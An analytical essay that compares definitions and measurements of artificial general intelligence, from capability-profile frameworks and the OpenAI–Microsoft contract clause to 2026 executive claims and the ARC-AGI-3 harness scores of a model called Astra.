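Burnell and colleagues describe one hypothetical system that scores above the sample median in all ten faculties and another that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. Even the first target is harder than it sounds, because most people who are average overall are below average in at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above the median in all ten. The real share would be larger, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it would still be well under half.

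The paper's illustrative profiles do not depict any real system. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good tests of other abilities are public, so models may have trained on the answers. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build better tests.

In a related DeepMind paper, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026) do put numbers on real models' uneven ability profiles, which researchers often call "jagged", though they give only two numbers for each model. For each task they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average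 of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which puts it 1.02 standard deviations below the average.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above. The "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of a model's own results across tasks, fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved most on the tasks where the older one was weakest.

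The example is only meant to show the method, but it also shows how much the results depend on the comparison group. The mathematics result is relative to experts, while the puzzle result is not. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would presumably look far better at mathematics, and its profile would look more uneven. The index measures only evenness, so a system that was equally poor at everything would get a perfect score of zero. To assess progress towards AGI, the 2026 paper instead uses the "floor", the general level of ability above which a system's particular strengths rise.

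### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to have at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult, and to be at least as skilled in them. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who disagree about much else in AI.

To make their definition measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of mental testing. Researchers gave people many tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of scores that rise and fall together. The result is a hierarchy with general intelligence, or g, at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026)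 explains that one standard version lists sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. Their own list has ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", where 100% means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
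| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around fixed dates and available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | summarise the ending of a draft novel read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
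| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil; answer questions without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | pick the flat shape that cannot be folded into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

(*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5 58%, but the domain scores add up to 57%.)

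Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe. It earned two of the four points for induction, which is working out a rule from examples. It missed the single point for adaptation, where the solver must discover an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. Induction and adaptation are the abilities closest to those tested by Chollet's ARC puzzles, and together they make up five points in a hundred. The definition therefore gives some credit for what Chollet regards as intelligence, but a system could score 95% without those five points.

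Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples instead of publishing a fixed set of questions. People judge whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but two careful graders may give the same model different scores. The scores above are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they are not estimates for the much stronger systems of late 2026.

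The standard is also stricter than its name suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain tested. A college degree alone would not be enough to reach that score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a different ambiguity in the definition, which leaves out autonomous action but does not specify whether a system that performs well only when prompted would qualify.

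### Averages and minimum requirements

The AGI score is the average of a system's scores in ten domains, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in eight domains and zero in the other two gets 80%. It would get zero if the AGI score were that of its weakest domain.

| Profile | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks in eight domains, none in two | 80% | 0% |
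| Full marks in nine domains, none in long-term memory storage | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects to averaging scores across domains because excellence in one domain can hide a complete absence of ability in another. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) instead requires an agent to pass a threshold in every family of tasks to reach a level, and its score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests. Burnell and colleagues also lean towards judging a system by its weakest faculty, since they hold that a system behind people in even one faculty has not matched the generality of human intelligence.

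Under Hendrycks's definition, a system becomes AGI at the same point by either method, because an average of 100% requires full marks everywhere. The methods give different measures of how close an incomplete system is. The minimum shows progress poorly because it gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, although GPT-5 is plainly more capable. The average shows this progress but can suggest that a system at 90% needs only a little more of the same kind of improvement.

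Long-term memory storage is the clearest case where an overall score would mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero in that domain would have what Hendrycks and colleagues call a form of amnesia. If a company hired it as an accountant, it might know tax law perfectly, but someone would have to explain the firm's structure, its clients and last week's corrections again every morning. Although memory storage makes up only a tenth of the score, lacking it would affect nearly every long job, and better mathematics would not compensate. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the scores for every domain.

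Developers can work around the problem by putting months of records into the model's input or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a brittle illusion of generality, since long inputs take a lot of computation and the method fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The practical part of this argument is good, but if a system with a database did remember everything the accountant's job required, it is hard to see why its memory would be an illusion. Burnell and colleagues propose testing how well the whole system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, and giving the human participants the same tools. This is more consistent with a definition based on abilities. They add that some tools would spoil a test. For example, if a system could look up historical dates on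 the Internet, the test would measure its ability to search rather than its knowledge of history.

A minimum score also depends heavily on how the domains are divided. In the list of sixteen human abilities, long-term storage and retrieval are one ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues separate them. If they were combined, GPT-5 would score 20% in the resulting domain, which would raise its minimum from zero to 20% with no change in the model. Its average would rise from 57% over ten equally weighted domains to about 61% over nine.

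A low score in one domain should not always disqualify a system. GPT-5 scored 3% out of a possible 10% for speed, where one of the tasks is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A machine that did everything a well-educated adult can do, but slowly, would fail a rule that required a minimum score in every domain, just as the amnesiac would, but many people would still call the machine generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. A sensible rule would set a minimum only for abilities that a system cannot replace with others, but researchers don't yet know which those are.

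### Whether human tests suit machines

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a few tests because human abilities are correlated. For example, people learn most of their vocabulary by working out what words mean in context, so a large vocabulary is some evidence of good reasoning. The same test can measure a language model's vocabulary correctly, but the result is much weaker evidence of reasoning, since the model may know the words because its training text contained each of them thousands of times.

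Morris and colleagues raised this concern in 2023, when they warned that researchers must check whether psychological tests suit computers before using them as benchmarks. It is also a version of Chollet's argument that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers had argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the psychology of human testing. Hendrycks and colleagues do draw on that psychology, and they cite two studies in which many AI abilities correlate strongly with the computation used in training. This correlation is weak support for using human tests, because it could mean only that larger models are better at most things.

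Burnell and colleagues mainly respond that they test the narrow abilities directly, and so rely less on inferring one ability from another. They also advise evaluators to rephrase questions, and they treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This answers much of the objection, but it does not show that a model which passes will cope with real work. They accept that the link between their faculties and real-world performance still needs evidence. A study that measured many models' profiles and then tracked how the models did in actual jobs would help settle this.

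A more basic objection is that humans are only one of many possible kinds of mind. A list of human faculties omits abilities that people lack, such as perceiving distance by laser, and may penalise a machine for lacking something that only brains need. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* calls this an "anthropomorphization trap". Burnell and colleagues concede that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines, and present their list as a starting point for revision. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nothing else to base the list on.

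Their answer is adequate if AGI means a machine that can do what people can do, since a machine that lacks a human ability then falls short by definition. It would not justify ranking minds in general, because a machine that scored 60% on the human list could have powers that no person has and be more capable overall than one that scored 90%.

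## Economic definitions and the ones executives use

An economic definition of AGI is based on how well a machine does human jobs, not on which human faculties it has. A machine that keeps a firm's books better than accountants do meets the standard for that job, even if it remembers and reasons differently from them. The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every phrase has more than one reasonable reading, and the same machine can qualify as AGI under one reading but not another.

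### The charter definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to direct each step. Software that drafts better contracts than a solicitor but waits for instructions on every clause would not qualify. The charter does not specify how long a system must work unsupervised, and an hour is very different from a year.

The plural "systems" also matters because, read literally, it allows a collection of specialised programs to count as AGI together, with one for tax returns, another for X-rays and another for driving lorries, although none of them is general. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the definition in OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, which became public as a trial exhibit. The contract uses the charter's wording in the singular, "a highly autonomous system", so a single system has to outperform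 humans at most economically valuable work.

The charter says "outperform humans" but doesn't specify which humans or by what measure. A translation program might make slightly more mistakes than a professional and cost a hundredth as much. Many customers would choose it as better value, even though the professional's translations are more accurate. The comparison also depends on whether the humans are allowed to use AI, because a translator who corrects the program's drafts may do better than the program alone for years.

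"Economically valuable work" presumably means work that people pay for. On that reading, looking after a child counts when a nursery worker does it but not when a parent does. The phrase doesn't require anyone to have adopted the machine. A system could outperform doctors at prescribing even if the law allowed only humans to prescribe.

Paraphrases often settle these questions implicitly. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's definition as a system that performs most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as or better than a human. The word "cognitive" excludes physical labour, and "as well as" means a machine can qualify by matching human performance.

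### How much work is "most"?

A hypothetical economy pays $100 billion a year in wages: $40 billion for digital work done entirely on a computer, $35 billion for physical work such as building and cleaning, and $25 billion for in-person work such as teaching and nursing. A new system does all the digital work better than people but can do nothing else.

| What counts as work | Share at which the system beats people |
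|---|---|
| All paid work, weighted by wages | 40% |
| All paid work, weighted by hours, if digital workers earn twice as much per hour as everyone else | 25% |
| Digital and in-person work | about 62% |
| Digital work only | 100% |

If "most" means more than half, the system fails by the first two counts and passes by the others. The charter's wording favours the first count, since building and cleaning are economically valuable. But someone who reads the charter as defining machine intelligence may leave out physical work, as Fortune's wording does, and reach a different result for the same system.

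The shares also change once people start using the system. Suppose it does all the digital work for a tenth of the old price, and customers buy the same amount as before. They now pay $4 billion for it, out of total spending of $64 billion. Digital work's share of spending falls from 40% to about 6%, although the system can still do all the same work. Customers would probably buy more digital work at the lower price, but they would have to buy ten times as much to bring its share back to 40%.

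If the system later learns to do all the physical work, and the price of that work also falls by 90%, customers pay $7.5 billion for automated work and $25 billion for in-person work. The system then does 75% of the economy's work if jobs are weighted by their original wages, but only 23% if they are weighted by what people now pay. A machine could therefore take over one kind of job after another without ever doing most of the economy's work, as measured by current spending.

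An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the weights in advance, for example by using 2018 wages. That keeps the target stable, but the list of jobs goes out of date. Most American workers in 1800 worked on farms. Ploughing, reaping and threshing machines now do most of that work far better than people did, and nobody thinks a combine harvester is a step towards general intelligence. The charter's "highly autonomous" requirement excludes a harvester that needs a driver, but a self-driving one could still count as part of a collection of systems. Only the 2019 contract requires breadth, because its singular wording means that one system has to do most of the work.

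### A definition with money attached

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. The deal gave it rights only to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and VentureBeat reported that such a system would be excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

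The clause became more important as the technology improved. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison quotes a December 2024 report on an undisclosed agreement that the companies had made in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

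The reported wording of this test requires the ability to earn $100 billion in profits, not the profits themselves, so someone would have to forecast what a system could make. "Only when" makes this ability a necessary condition but leaves open whether the agreement required anything else.

The figure came from the limit on investors' returns, not from an estimate of what a generally intelligent machine would earn. It was a sensible contract term because it protected the investors' full return before OpenAI could cut Microsoft off. It works badly as a definition of AGI because profit depends on competition as well as ability. Suppose a system saves its customers $200 billion and costs $20 billion to run. A sole supplier might charge $150 billion and make $130 billion in profit. If several rivals offered equally good systems, the price might fall to $25 billion and the profit to $5 billion,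 with no change in what the system can do. A program that only chose advertisements could also meet the profit condition if it earned enough.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the two companies had agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune. The Decoder pointed out that the companies did not name the panel's members or publish its criteria. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called a contractual dispute almost inevitable because the agreement was so opaque and so much money depended on it. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but did not state it.

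Two months later they stopped relying on it. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | through 2032, not exclusive |
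| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned in the announcement |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | restricted until AGI | allowed |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the payments are 20% of OpenAI's revenue. The April announcement does not contain the word AGI, but GeekWire confirms that the companies removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models. In Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, Alex Heath concludes that OpenAI valued access to other companies' cloud computing more than the right to declare AGI. That is plausible, though neither company has confirmed it, and a calendar date is also much easier to enforce than a judgement that AGI has been reached.

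The change came as Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to trial against the company over its conversion from a nonprofit. Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk's Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Musk wanted the court to determine whether OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, were approaching AGI. A judge would have had to choose a definition of AGI before deciding that question.

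### What executives mean

OpenAI has described AGI in several ways. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and paid work. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". Taken literally, that would include a chess program, because the phrase doesn't specify which tasks the system must do better. The filing was only summarising the company's mission, so it would be unfair to treat the phrase as a considered definition.

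Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. That autumn, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they plan to "define what that means" at that point. This goal is narrower than the charter's, since a machine could run excellent experiments but be unable to manage a shop. It would be easier to test, but only if OpenAI set the criteria before it had a system to judge.

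Altman still uses the term AGI, which appears twice in his *Our principles* (April 2026) but is never defined there. According to *OpenAIが上場準備へ「すべての人にAGIを」* (Raymond, 2026), OpenAI's plan of June 2026 promises a "personal AGI" to everyone on Earth. Under the charter's definition, that would be a machine that does most jobs better than people can, but the promise is much smaller if the phrase means a very good assistant.

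Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. He also expects developers to be able to run millions of copies, each working much faster than a person. Amodei demands far more skill than the charter does, over a narrower range of work. In the invented economy, a system could meet his description while doing only the digital 40%. He doesn't require it to learn from as little experience as people do, which was Chollet's central concern. The number of copies depends on how many chips a company owns, so that part of his description concerns scale of use rather than the ability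 of one system.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told The Verge in January 2024 that he had no pithy definition of general intelligence and thought its breadth was the important part. By July 2025 he was writing about "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals, which he contrasted with using AI centrally to automate all valuable work. That description covers who should benefit and how, but it sets no level of ability at which a system would qualify, so nobody could show that Meta had or hadn't built one.

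Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, has come closer to a concrete test. In 2023, before he joined Microsoft, he proposed asking a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. He called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI. The task requires planning, negotiation and sustained work, which most exams do not measure. But the result also depends on luck and competitors. If a thousand copies of the same system opened shops selling similar goods, most would fail. In a later interview he defined AGI as a general-purpose learning system that performs well in all human-level training environments, including those involving physical labour. By that definition, a system that did only the digital work in the invented economy would be far from AGI.

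AGI appears in some documents that carry legal liability, although its meaning is unsettled. The 2019 contract defines it, and OpenAI used the word in the opening paragraph of its filing against Musk. A share prospectus is a stricter test of a company's willingness to use the term, because investors can sue over false statements in one. Anthropic and OpenAI each submitted a draft prospectus to the US regulator in June 2026, but Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that both did so confidentially, so outsiders could not see whether either draft used or defined the term. OpenAI made its "personal AGI" promise in a separate public document on the day it announced its draft.

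### Commercial interest and observable effects

Critics suspect that companies choose whichever definition of AGI is most profitable for them. The Decoder complained that the October 2025 arrangement let those with the most at stake decide whether AGI had been reached. The contract's history partly supports this suspicion, since commercial interests shaped its terms more than any discovery about intelligence did. The profit test came from what OpenAI owed its investors, and the companies dropped the AGI trigger when other terms suited them better.

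Commercial interest is a much weaker explanation for the charter's definition. OpenAI published the charter fifteen months before the Microsoft deal, and Gubrud had described AGI in terms of replacing human workers in 1997. The incentives also vary by party and situation. While the clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. In Musk's lawsuit, a low threshold helped Musk and a high one helped OpenAI. A speaker's financial stake is a good reason to examine a claim about AGI closely, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

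Defenders of economic definitions can reply that effects on work are observable and are what most people care about. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a version of this argument in February 2025, when he dismissed the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone and proposed looking for world economic growth of about 10% a year instead. The argument has some merit, because a developer can train a model on questions like those in a test, but a business that relies on the model to keep its accounts will eventually find out if the accounts are wrong.

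But growth is a poor measure of generality. Electricity transformed production without being intelligent. A system slightly worse than human clerks but almost free could eliminate most clerical jobs. A far more capable system might have little effect for years because of regulation or slow adoption. Some important abilities would also barely affect wages or output. Altman's example of a new risk is a model that makes it easier to create a pathogen, which would not count as economically valuable work.

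The charter's definition is a better test than Nadella's because it compares a machine with people at particular jobs instead of inferring ability from the whole economy. To apply it, an evaluator would have to make several choices that the charter leaves open: which jobs to include, which year's wages to weight them by, which workers to compare the machine with, and how much supervision and what running cost to allow.

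## Whether AGI has already arrived

Some researchers think such careful comparisons are unnecessary, because language models met any sensible standard for AGI years ago. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued this about ChatGPT and its rivals in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compared those models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People still regard ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer, because its users could program it for many kinds of calculation.

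### The argument from open-ended language

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument has four steps.

1. A narrow system performs one task, or a fixed set of tasks, that its engineers chose and trained it for.
2. A language model can also perform tasks that its designers never thought of, if a user describes them or gives a few examples.
3. People can describe almost any mental task in words, so the range of tasks has no fixed limit.
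4. A system with that range is general even if it makes many mistakes, and fixing every mistake would take a superintelligence.

One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". No engineer trained a model to find them, but a user can explain the task in a sentence.

Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still be able to play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

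The argument is weakest on skill. It shows that models can attempt a wide range of tasks, but does little to show that they do them well. The 2023 essay claims that models perform "competently" at nearly any task people can do, provided it can be expressed in words and scored. Morris and colleagues, however, rated the same chatbots below competent at most tasks that year. A correctly programmed ENIAC produced the right answer when its parts worked, whereas a 2023 chatbot could draft a legal brief and invent the court cases in it.

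Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, described Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay as one of many premature announcements. He recalled that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. That history is a good reason for caution, but unlike Minsky, who was predicting a result, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing systems that anyone could try.

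### The argument from the human standard

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that general intelligence requires depth as well as breadth. Erika Johnson summarises the commentary for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its main passages.

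- General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of ability. Clear cases show what is enough: people have it and pocket calculators do not.
- It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mechanism or superintelligence.
- We judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, so we should accept the same evidence from machines.
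- Language models have provided more of this evidence than we usually ask of a person.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second, expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly every human.

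Chen and colleagues are right that a human-level standard shouldn't require more than people can do. But *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as interchangeable. The terms differ in meaning whenever a definition of AGI adds a further condition. OpenAI's charter, for example, requires autonomy, and Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not set their own goals. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks intelligence requires autonomy, but an oracle still wouldn't meet the charter's definition of AGI.

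Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found another shift in the commentary by Chen and colleagues. They first describe general intelligence as the ability to handle "almost all" of the mental tasks people can manage, but later treat the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. If controlling a body is partly a cognitive task, their definition already includes it. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. They could also say that "almost all" allows an exception, but they would then have to explain how many a system may have.

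They also dismiss the objection that models need far more data than children do. In their example, a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. This is true of chess skill, but they assume that speed of learning is not part of intelligence, and Chollet holds that it is.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that Chen's group had mistaken approximation for intelligence. A benchmark isolates one skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train on similar questions. Quattrociocchi's group cited medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the cases. If a model diagnoses a case equally well without the scan, it is presumably relying on something else.

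They also cite an estimate that AI will raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence because slow adoption could explain such a small gain.

Their deeper objection is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then sorted pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason abstractly about people. Similarly, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe how language models and human evaluators often gave news sources the same reliability ratings but used different criteria. When evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to answer confidently even if the input mentioned the uncertainty.

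Chen's group could answer that these differences are visible in behaviour. The pigeon fails as soon as it gets a different kind of task, and the overconfident model fails a test that scores confidence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already argued more generally in 2023 that a system that passes a test shouldn't also have to be built in a certain way, and that anyone who finds the test insufficient should improve it.

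The reply's appeal to history doesn't support a requirement about mechanism either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter as an example of the original standard, but that definition counts only the rewards an agent collects. They also cite Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus and who likewise score what a system can do. Both definitions do support the better part of the reply, the demand for competence across many tasks.

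The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, raises a harder problem for judging intelligence by behaviour alone. Someone could in principle write a table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies there would pass any typed test without being intelligent. No real machine works that way, because the table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks its size doesn't affect the principle. He adds that knowing how a thing was made is proper evidence. For example, a glance is normally enough to recognise a piece of fruit, but not in a shop known to stock convincing fakes.

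Maudlin's example refutes the claim that the right outputs guarantee intelligence. It has less force against functionalism, which philosophers usually take to define mental states by their roles inside a system as well as by the system's outputs. A functionalist can deny that the table is intelligent because nothing inside it plays the role of reasoning. To judge language models the same way, a functionalist would need evidence about their internal workings, and Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, concedes that researchers "do not understand why we were successful" in building them.

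Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, uses "functionalism" more loosely, for the view that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. He calls the argument circular, since engineers train models to produce human-sounding language and then treat that language as evidence of a mind. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, but a much weaker one to evidence from mathematics and programming, where an answer can sound convincing and still be wrong. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

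Other critics want a different standard of comparison. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, denies that human minds and language models are directly comparable. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) proposes judging both by process, looking for features such as trying and revising ideas, working on a problem over time and responding to uncertainty. It counts sampling and discarding many answers as a machine example of trial and revision, but holds that today's agents only "display" persistence and well-judged confidence. Applying one criterion to people and machines avoids the charge of bias, but an evaluator would need a way to distinguish having a feature from only displaying it.

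If AGI is defined by what a system can do, how the system works is not a separate requirement. The mechanism still matters as evidence, because nobody can test every situation, and knowing how a system reaches its answers helps predict where it will fail.

### What Huang and Brockman claimed

In 2026, executives made bolder announcements with much less argument. Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, but R&D World reports that he was using a modest test. An AI agent would have to create an app that was briefly popular and worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "0%". His test requires neither breadth nor lasting success, and an agent might pass it by luck with enough attempts.

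Brockman said around the same time that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether OpenAI had AGI. By September he was more confident. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought that one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

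Fried reports that Brockman was asked at the launch briefing on 3 September whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. He replied, "I think it might be about this model", left users to decide, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes The New Stack's account of Brockman's answer when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

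Huang's full post on 6 September read "AGI has arrived." It was his second such declaration of the year. TechSpot notes that he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw in the first.

OpenAI claimed less than either man. On its release page, it calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but does not call it AGI or claim that it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, the charter's standard for AGI. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra.

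Astra did not beat its rivals on every test on the release page, so the scores do not show that it alone has reached AGI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra did much better than its rivals on other tests, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover.

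### Why Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that sends requests to the model over a game's many turns. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the model's own notes between requests. If Astra works out that a switch rotates a bridge but does not write this down, it may have to work it out again.

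The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the information available to the model at each step. The harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, a process called compaction condenses it so that Astra can continue from earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
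|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are Astra's best results on each harness. They come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. With OpenAI's context management, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting. On these games, keeping track of earlier work seems to have mattered much more than extra reasoning at each step. The adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved.

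The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions. OpenAI's release page lists 99.9% for Astra beside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is the fairer figure to compare with a rival's score. The adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do as OpenAI supplies it. It is also closer to how people think in one respect, since a person doesn't forget every thought they don't write down. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness.

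With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for only those people who completed the level. The results are strong evidence that Astra learns these small games efficiently, and its notes help to explain how. In one game, it used its own shorthand to record a plan for moving coloured parts in order: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize called the results a major milestone, though not proof of AGI.

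### Comparing Astra with many tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which grew out of the research community around Goertzel, published a wider comparison, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The report notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition or test, and finds that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It compares Astra's results with proposals from several decades, including the Turing test, employment tests, robotics, driving and scientific discovery.

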